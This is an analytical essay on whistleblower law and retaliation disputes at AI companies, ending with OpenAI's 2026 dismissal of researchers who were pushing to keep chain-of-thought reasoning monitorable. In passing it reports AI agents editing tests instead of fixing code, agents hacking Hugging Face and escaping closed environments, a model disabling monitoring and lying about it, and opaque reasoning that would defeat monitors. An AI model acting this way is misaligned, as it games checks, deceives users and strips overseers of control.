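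In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a whistleblower must prove that a manager resented him. The case arose under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law against corporate fraud with almost the same two-step test. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and UBS later dismissed him. UBS argued in court that Murray had no evidence that the supervisor bore him any animus, but the justices unanimously held that he didn't need such evidence.

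In *Lawson*, however, Kruger accepted that California's law "does require proof of retaliatory intent". This is mostly consistent with *Murray*, where the federal justices used "retaliatory intent" to mean something like hostility. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that a plaintiff still has to show intent, in the sense that the employer acted because of the report. (*Murray* does not bind California courts on California law in any case.) The distinction matters for AI companies, where a manager may like and respect a researcher and still remove her because her objections are delaying a launch. He would then have acted because of what she reported, even without a grudge.

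Murray eventually lost the verdict he had won at trial. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. According to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict again in 2025 because it considered that instruction too loose. The judges said a report has to "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal, and it isn't enough that such reports generally tend to get people dismissed. Murray replied that at least ten other appeals courts used the looser wording, but the Supreme Court declined to hear his case again in November 2025. Kruger quotes the looser wording without objection in *Lawson*, so a plaintiff in California may have an easier time than Murray did.

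### Whom the newer laws cover

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor and published in June 2025, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn things that AI developers do not disclose. That September the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which partly fills the gap left by section 1102.5. An employee can now report, without pointing to a breach of some other law, that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53 itself. The contributing-factor test applies here too.

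The law also requires an internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), staff must be able to report anonymously, the employer must update them monthly on its investigation, and officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. Such summaries would have been useful at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors learned about alleged lapses in safety procedures from screenshots that one executive passed to another.

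SB 53 is narrow, though. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, as well as ordinary programmers who come across a frightening test result. The danger must also involve roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so a robot that might crush one worker doesn't qualify. People outside these limits have to rely on section 1102.5.

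The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It could apply to OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in 2026, but Google, Figure AI and xAI dismissed the three plaintiffs before the law took effect.

The European Union gives employees more protection. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Once a person shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions. She does not have to prove the link that Lawson and Murray spent years arguing over. Under the directive's preamble, her motives for reporting don't affect whether she is protected. But she must report a breach of EU law, so the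 directive doesn't protect her if she reports a risk that no rule covers.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law, and would stop employers from forcing the resulting disputes into private arbitration. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

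### Chatterjee v. Google

Chatterjee's case is unusual because other researchers tested the technical claim in public. It resembles many safety disputes in that an employee said a result was unsound when the company had money and reputation at stake. The claim was not about safety in the ordinary sense, since nobody gets hurt when a program places a memory block badly.

A chip contains large components called macros, such as blocks of memory, and millions of small logic cells. The positions of the macros affect the length of the connecting wires and the speed of the chip, and human engineers can spend months on the layout. In the 2021 *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a Google system that learns to place macros by trial and error. It places one macro at a time and receives a score for the finished layout, based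 mainly on estimated wire length and congestion. They reported that the system produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers, and that Google had used it on its own AI chips.

Chatterjee and several colleagues at Google compared the system with older techniques and concluded that the older ones did as well or better. One was simulated annealing, in which a program tries random changes to a layout, accepting many that make the layout worse at first and fewer as it runs. Google refused to let Chatterjee and his colleagues publish their findings and dismissed him in March 2022.

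He alleges that Google relied on the paper's claims while negotiating a cloud-computing deal with another company, and that it dismissed him for objecting. The deal matters legally as well as financially, because misleading a customer about the method could be fraud rather than just bad science, and section 1102.5 protects reports of fraud.

Google replied that it had fired him with cause but gave no details. It stood by the *Nature* paper and said the critical follow-up had not met its standards for publication. Anna Goldie, one of the paper's two lead researchers, publicly accused him of waging a misinformation campaign against her and her co-lead, Azalia Mirhoseini. If a court agreed with her, Google might have an independent reason for firing him, because a company may fire someone for mistreating colleagues even if he is right about their research.

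A group at the University of California, San Diego, including the chip-design specialist Andrew Kahng, then tested the method by reconstructing parts that Google had not released and running the system on public chip designs. They reported in 2023 that simulated annealing and a commercial tool generally produced better layouts. Igor Markov, another specialist, argued in a 2024 review that the paper's main claims did not hold up.

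Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the system by letting it practise on other chips first. They also said the group had used far less computing power, stopped the training early, and tested the system on designs for older manufacturing processes. The pre-training objection is strong because the original paper's central idea was that the system improves with experience. But Google's chip designs are confidential, so outsiders could not give the system the same experience, and Google released a pre-trained version only in 2024.

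Each side also had interests that the other could cite. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software, and the Google researchers complained that he had not disclosed this in his critique. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that applies AI to chip design and benefits if people believe the 2021 result. Readers who distrust all of them can still examine the San Diego group's code and layouts, although running the code takes expertise and a lot of computing power.

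*Nature* also investigated. In September 2023 its editors attached a note warning that critics had questioned the performance claims, and Kahng retracted an admiring commentary he had written for the journal in 2021. A year later *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum in which the researchers explained more of their method. The paper has not been retracted. The editors had in effect reviewed its merits without having to take a view on Chatterjee's dismissal, though they were deciding whether to retract a paper their own journal had published. Specialists still disagree about whether the method beats the best commercial tools.

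None of this settles the lawsuit, because the legal question is what Chatterjee had reasonable cause to believe before Google dismissed him. The San Diego results came out a year after his dismissal, so he could not have relied on them. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean cite a court filing in which a Google investigator recalled him saying that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. If that account is accurate, it could hurt his case more than any benchmark. He did have experiments suggesting that the method was weaker than advertised, but weakness does not by itself show fraud.

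### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Gruendel was Figure AI's head of product safety. He says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after what he calls his most direct and best documented complaints. He sued in federal court in California that November.

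Gruendel says he prepared a safety plan to present to two prospective investors, who then put money into the company, and that Figure gutted the plan in the same month the funding round closed. The round valued Figure at $39 billion. His lawyers suggest that investors could see the gutting of the plan as fraud. As with Google's cloud deal, the allegation turns a complaint about danger into one about a possible breach of the law.

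According to Gruendel, Figure told him it was letting him go because of a change in business direction. After he sued, a spokesman said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. Giving two different explanations is a problem for an employer under the contributing-factor test, because the employer has to prove what it would have done without the complaints. But the different explanations do not show that retaliation was the real reason, since companies often give departing employees a vague and polite explanation, and the real reason may have been performance.

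The most useful evidence would be what managers wrote about Gruendel's work before he started complaining. Poor reviews from that period would support Figure, while good reviews followed by a sudden decline would support Gruendel, though not conclusively. Lawson's scores, for example, fell sharply over time, but the court record doesn't show whether he got worse at his job or his supervisor turned against him.

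His technical claims are easier to check than most claims about AI. Engineers can measure how hard a robot arm hits a sensor, compare the result with published limits for machines that work near people, and check whether the refrigerator door has a gash in it. But a strong robot isn't necessarily dangerous. Cars can also fracture skulls, and people accept them because of brakes, rules and barriers. To judge Figure's robots, an assessor would need to know how often they malfunction, whether they stop when they touch someone, and how close Figure lets people get to them. A dispute over a dismissal may end without anyone examining these questions.

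### Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early engineers and rose to lead work on the tools researchers used to refine its chatbot, Grok, after initial training. He sued on 9 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public three days later, in the largest such offering ever.

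Most of the complaint is about Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. Kim says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. According to Financial Express, Kim alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Ba also allegedly misrepresented figures about a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit required by EU law, until Musk intervened. In mid-September 2025, Kim was about to present his safety findings to the company's leaders when, he says, Ba called him in and told him they should go their separate ways.

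The timing would help Kim show a link to his complaints, since Ba allegedly acted just before an event where others would have heard them. If Ba gave no specific reason, the company has no explanation from that day to rely on, but it could still offer one later, for instance by showing that it had decided to replace Kim before he scheduled the presentation. Neither company had commented publicly when the suit was reported.

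Kim may have more trouble with the earlier step of showing that he made a protected disclosure. His lawyers write that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That is mainly a prediction, and the court may have to decide whether predicting a violation counts as disclosing one. The alleged deception over Grok Code 1 is more specific, but section 1102.5 refers to state, federal and local rules, and the audit was a European requirement. SB 53 might have suited his complaint better, but the governor signed it about two weeks after Kim lost his job. Even under that law, someone who led research tooling might not have counted as safety staff.

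There are obvious reasons to question Kim's motives. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to settle quickly, and a lawsuit filed that week attracts far more attention than it would at any other time. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had announced him as its president a week before he sued, and being known as the man xAI silenced could help him there. He had also waited almost nine months to sue. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* quotes a cheerful farewell he posted in October 2025, which praised the systems his team had built "to accelerate Grok's development".

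A lawyer for xAI will presumably read that post to the jury, but it is weak evidence because people who have just lost a job and need another rarely denounce their former employer in public. The filing date is also weak evidence. It may show that Kim wanted leverage, but Ba's reasons in September 2025 cannot have depended on what Kim did the following June.

Public evidence already supports part of the safety claim. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. The episode shows that Grok's safeguards failed badly at least once, and it is consistent with Kim's warnings about discrimination, but it is not evidence that Grok could help anyone build a weapon. To establish that, specialists would have to test the model with and without its safeguards and compare its answers with what a person can find elsewhere.

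Kim's decision not to blame Musk also deserves some caution, because it strengthens the claim that Ba was acting against company policy and avoids a direct attack on a very rich and combative owner. Ba left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, so both sides may now find it convenient to blame him. Messages between Ba and Musk from 2025 would show whether Musk gave the orders that Kim describes.

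### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries, including energy and intelligence. It found clear evidence of retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases (57%). The sources were inconclusive in another three, which would bring the share to 67% if retaliation occurred in all of them. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and at least 13% received death threats.

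These figures don't show how likely a whistleblower is to suffer retaliation. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support organisation. Retaliation can itself make a whistleblower famous, so people who suffered it are more likely to appear on such lists.

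In a hypothetical example, 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and employers punish 100 of them. If a list of notable cases includes 6% of the punished employees and 0.5% of the other 900, it will contain 6 cases with retaliation and 4.5 without. Retaliation then appears in 57% of the listed cases, although employers punished only 10% of the employees who reported wrongdoing.

The bias could also run the other way. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only successful reports, meaning those that had some effect on the wrongdoing. It leaves out employees whose companies dismissed and discredited them before anybody listened, and who may have been treated worse than the famous ones. A real base rate would require following everyone who made a report, including those whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. The sample is also small, so even as an estimate for the lists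 themselves, 17 out of 30 is compatible with anything from about 39% to 73%.

The study is more useful on motives. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have had moral reasons, at least 33% had a grudge, and at least 27% had a financial incentive. Many had moral reasons as well as a grudge or a financial incentive. Beri and Baker inferred these motives from interviews and news reports and tried to correct for the fact that such sources probably make whistleblowers look better. Still, at least ten people with a grudge made reports that had an effect, which is good evidence that someone with a grudge can make a true claim. The study can't show how often angry employees are right, because the lists would leave out most of those who were wrong.

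Beri and Baker nevertheless want governments to pay AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10–30%. This deliberately gives the reporter a financial interest in the company's guilt. They accept that rewards will attract false reports, but argue that these do little harm as long as they fail. That depends on how well the regulator checks reports. The commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, and Beri and Baker cite complaints that it has only 30 to 50 staff to check tips.

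### What a verdict would decide

In a retaliation suit, the court has to decide why an employer dismissed someone, but not whether the system was safe. Gruendel could win because he had reasonable cause to believe that Figure was breaking the law, even if tests later showed that the robots were harmless. He could also lose because his work really was poor, even if the robots were as dangerous as he said. Kim wants damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully, neither of which would make xAI test Grok or withdraw it.

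A lawsuit can still indirectly help answer the safety question, because each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, as happened when Musk sued OpenAI. But many employees sign agreements to take disputes to private arbitration, where the public sees very little. SpaceX tried to enforce such agreements against eight engineers it had dismissed over a letter criticising Musk's sexual remarks on social media. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that they could stay in open court, relying on a 2022 law about sexual harassment. That law would not cover someone whose only complaint was that a chatbot was dangerous. Employers can also settle, usually on confidential terms, and the test results outsiders want to see may then stay private.

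## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: exit agreements and the dismissal of safety staff

Until May 2024, OpenAI could cancel equity that employees had already earned if they left without promising not to criticise the company. Unlike a confidential settlement, this could keep former employees quiet without anyone having sued. OpenAI gave up this power after one researcher refused to make the promise and the press found out why.

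In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was again arguing with safety staff about what they may tell outsiders. It dismissed three researchers who had been pressing it to keep its models' reasoning readable. The company says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers say this is a pretext.

### The exit agreements

Employees of AI companies usually earn their equity over several years. Once it has vested, meaning they have worked long enough to own it, the employer normally can't take it back. But OpenAI staff held units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and the legal documents governing those units allowed the company to cancel them.

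Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that an employee who resigned from OpenAI received exit papers containing a promise never to disparage the company and a ban on telling anyone that the promise existed. If she didn't sign, she could lose all her vested units. OpenAI could also let her keep the units but exclude her from the sales in which staff turned them into cash.

The agreements gave former employees a financial reason to stay silent, though the public would have assumed they were independent. A researcher who had left OpenAI could no longer be fired, but an honest answer to a reporter's question could still cost her most of her savings. Because she also had to keep the agreement secret, the reporter couldn't tell whether she had no complaints or had promised not to criticize the company.

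Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, although he estimated that the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to say publicly that he had refused.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. This doesn't prove he knew, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but anyone who sees the documents can check the signature, unlike his claim that he didn't know. That OpenAI never used the power is a weak defence, because a threat that works doesn't have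 to be carried out.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to disparage the company, except where the promise bound both sides.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not cover most of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential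 information about risks public after other routes had failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees decide for themselves when the other routes have failed, and they might give a rival something valuable. The signatories said that trade secrets deserved protection. The independent organisation was meant to make such leaks unnecessary by letting staff take concerns to outside experts through a channel the company had agreed to. OpenAI was working with outside experts by 2026, but the company and its staff disagreed about what the rules were.

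### Reading a model's reasoning

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak studied how well people can follow a model's reasoning. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown of AI development. Later, 394 OpenAI employees petitioned for such a slowdown. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside group that studies AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend.

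Since late 2024 OpenAI has built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps on an internal scratchpad, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If an engineer asks an AI agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead, the result looks fine, but the scratchpad may contain a line about changing the tests being much easier. A person can read that line, or a second model can search thousands of scratchpads for similar ones. OpenAI's researchers used scratchpads to investigate how hundreds of its agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

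The text is informative because the model uses it. A standard language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Engineers could build a model that feeds its intermediate results back to itself as lists of numbers instead of words. Numbers can carry more information than words, so this might make the model more capable, but a person would have nothing to read. Researchers call this hidden reasoning "neuralese" or "opaque recurrence".

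Even today's models can leave things out of their chains of thought, and if developers train a model not to write suspicious thoughts, it may learn to act on them without writing them down. A company therefore loses less safety by switching to an opaque design if the written reasoning was already incomplete.

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this way of monitoring models. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that some AI company workers were discussing more opaque models by the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted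 a link to it in a company chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal.

This was a request for a halt decision, since the companies would agree not to build a type of model even if it worked better. OpenAI had a financial reason to resist. The researchers wanted a joint commitment because a company that held back alone would fall behind its rivals. But people from different companies can hardly agree on which designs to rule out without discussing designs, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Balesni's work therefore brought him close to the line he was later accused of crossing.

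OpenAI doesn't dispute the general safety argument. Pachocki has said publicly that the ability to monitor chains of thought is fragile and getting worse, and the company agrees that preserving it requires an industry-wide commitment. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* also reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems while working. In one case, its GPT-6 Astra model reportedly lied to the user about having done so. It remains unclear whether OpenAI would give up a more powerful design to keep the reasoning readable.

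Outsiders could check part of this without learning how the model is built. For example, a tester can add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether someone reading only the scratchpad could tell. If readers detect the hint's influence less often with each new model, monitoring is getting worse, regardless of who first raised the concern. OpenAI says it has published tests of how well readers can monitor a model through its scratchpad.

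### From a leak to three dismissals

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI started looking for the source.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face |
| August | Balesni and colleagues write their proposal; METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publishes its report on the hack |
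| 1 September | The Information publishes its story about Astra |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators continuing access to OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI's security team questions Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asks the three to unlock their personal phones |
| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses the three in simultaneous meetings, about a week after inspecting the phones |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies |
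| 9 October | OpenAI's research leaders reply |
| 22 October | The *Wall Street Journal* publishes its account of the investigation |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. They may have happened slightly earlier, because the first news report appeared that day and OpenAI had already told its staff.

### METR and Greenblatt

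Korbak says OpenAI fired him over work it had assigned to him. He was the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details, no other reason and nothing in writing.

Balesni says OpenAI told him something similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

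Nobody disputes that OpenAI let METR investigate or that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, but there is disagreement about the limits. In their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they then stood.

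OpenAI staff had disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from viewing its intellectual property, while Korbak objected that METR would not get enough access. The dispute could have given managers a reason to resent him, but also an honest reason to fear that he would show METR what they had refused to show it.

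Greenblatt's several roles make the rules harder to apply. METR had contracted him to help read the agents' logs, he had written the proposal against opaque designs, and according to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named him as the suspected leaker. A message to him about the logs could be part of Korbak's job, but a message about the design of an unreleased model would not be. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he first removed the company's secrets. If OpenAI gave that permission in writing, somebody could compare it with the document he sent to see whether he shared only what it allowed.

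### Disappearing messages

When OpenAI's security officers inspected the phones, they found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for such communication, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

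Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That is a fair general defence, since a thief who steals the phone finds less on it. But OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in keeping a record of what its staff told outside investigators about a serious incident. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can show whether the researchers leaked anything.

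It would help to know when they turned the setting on. If a chat had used it for months before the article about Astra, it was probably a habit, but it would look much worse if somebody turned it on the day after OpenAI announced a leak investigation. The researchers did not mention Signal in their letter, which may be part of what OpenAI meant when it said the problem went beyond what they had described.

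### The executive's email

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She agrees that she had access, but says the company gave it to her for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. In her account, quoted by Financial Express, IT did not act on the request and her phone's mail app mixed the two inboxes. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and did not share the email's contents.

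OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, which leaves open what the problem was. The company may think that Wang read more than one email she shouldn't have, or that she used what she read. In the letter, the researchers mention rumours that somebody had shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check. Her first request to IT and her message to the executive should both have left records. Mail servers often log which messages a user opens and when, so someone who browsed an executive's correspondence would probably leave a different pattern from someone who opened one message and reported it straight away.

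### The alleged leak

All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. In the letter, they write that they were not The Information's source and don't know who was. They add that they had no reason to leak because the article damaged their work on limits between companies. Greenblatt also denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information.

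Their point about motive is plausible, since a report that OpenAI had a powerful opaque design would encourage rivals to build one. But it doesn't settle much, because someone alarmed about the design might equally have leaked it, hoping public anger would stop it.

OpenAI has not accused the dismissed staff of talking to the press in its public statements. According to the initial report, summarised in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company accused them of sharing information with an outside safety organisation. An employee could have told Greenblatt too much even if Greenblatt told nobody else, and the article could have come from someone with no connection to either of them. The Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging meeting rooms at OpenAI. The company therefore had good reason to worry about its secrets,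 but it also had other leaks to consider.

### "A significant breach of trust"

OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct". It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or which rule each broke, and the three say they never received a written explanation.

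OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and can protect the people it dismisses. Publishing a detailed accusation against them could also lead to a defamation suit or reveal the secret OpenAI wants to protect. But a company that had dismissed someone for a bad reason would give the same explanation for its silence.

An earlier dismissal may have made OpenAI more careful about what it discloses. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong and that the explanation made the company look worse. If OpenAI's lawyers also concluded that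 explaining a dismissal can backfire, they would have advised the company to say little in 2026 whether or not it had a good case.

### Pretext, misconduct or a mistake

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He later allowed that the company might instead have run a bad investigation after an exhausting summer. In that case, the researchers would be innocent, but OpenAI would have believed what it said about them.

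There is some evidence for OpenAI's denial. Before the dismissals, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI evidently tolerated a lot of criticism from them, and there is no sign that it dismissed hundreds of employees for signing the pacing petition. Still, a company may tolerate gloomy posts but have much less patience for someone who tries to restrict its next model or argues for giving investigators more access to its systems.

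That all three were safety advocates is only limited evidence that the investigation was biased. The leak concerned a design that safety researchers opposed, and the suspected recipient was a safety researcher, so even an honest investigator would have started with people who worked on the subject and knew Greenblatt.

A comparison with other employees would be more useful, because the security team also questioned people besides these three. If the team had found twenty employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders, and OpenAI had dismissed only the three who campaigned for monitoring, that would strongly suggest a pretext, unless those three had done something else. OpenAI's explanation would be more believable if it had also dismissed a salesman for sending the same kind of messages to a customer.

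Dated documents would also help. A manager's message from August proposing to get rid of Korbak because of the argument over METR would be hard for OpenAI to explain away. A written rule from before the summer against using Signal with outside parties would support the company, particularly if the researchers had acknowledged it. An independent expert bound by confidentiality could also read any surviving messages and documents and judge whether they contain secrets. The public would then learn whether a breach had occurred without learning how Astra works.

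Whistleblower law may not cover the outside conversations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says California protects reports to the government or within the company, but not disclosures to private organisations or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. He was writing before the researchers had given their side, and he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

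The researchers might do better to rely on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak says he had raised concerns about monitoring for months. SB 53 was in force when he and his colleagues lost their jobs, and it probably covers them as safety staff. They would still have to show that the law protects what they reported, and a general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor may not describe a "specific and substantial danger". If they succeeded, the contributing-factor test would require OpenAI to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

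### What followed

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also wanted the company to share the letter internally.

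None of the three bodies appears to have replied in public. The 9 October reply came from OpenAI's research leaders, who defended the decision and said they agreed about monitoring. That statement is weak evidence because, as Mowshowitz observes, OpenAI would say it supported these recommendations even if it didn't. Clear written rules for talking to evaluators would be better evidence, and OpenAI could publish them without discussing anyone's dismissal.

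The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far this doesn't seem to have happened. On 22 October OpenAI said it had run a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood to assess its safety systems, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Like OpenAI, Anthropic guards its designs. When it gave METR staff employee-like access that month, it told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks. Such a rule protects a real commercial secret, but it may also prevent evaluators inside either company from seeing directly whether the next model will reason in a form that people can read.

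Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. The three had not yet commented, and nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly shared. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed. Members of Congress had their own reason to take a popular position, because midterm elections were days away. A letter from them also can't compel OpenAI to hand over its investigation file.

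California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers. He sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena the week of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into its security incidents, and sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit concerns the Hugging Face attack and how OpenAI tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted communications. If a court orders fuller disclosure, messages about METR's investigation could become public, and some might show what OpenAI had told Korbak he could share. None of the three researchers appears to have sued.

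It is hard to tell how the dismissals have affected the staff who remain. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, and Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell evaluators what was going on. Both are parties to the dispute, but frightened colleagues would also be most likely to confide in them. Mowshowitz noted that no current OpenAI employees had commented. They may be afraid, they may not know what happened, or the company's lawyers may have told them to keep quiet.

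The quarterly summaries that directors receive under SB 53 might eventually provide better evidence. A sharp fall in safety reports after October would suggest that staff had become afraid to speak, unless something else had also changed. OpenAI's directors should be able to see such a fall, but the public would see it only if the directors published the figures.

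## OpenAI, 2026: training pauses and a shelved model during fundraising

The directors with the most reason to look for such a fall sit on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced systems and reportedly shelved a model it had planned to release. It was seeking investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Both training pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had got out of closed environments. The halts may mean that OpenAI put safety before money, but after those incidents halting may also have been good for business.

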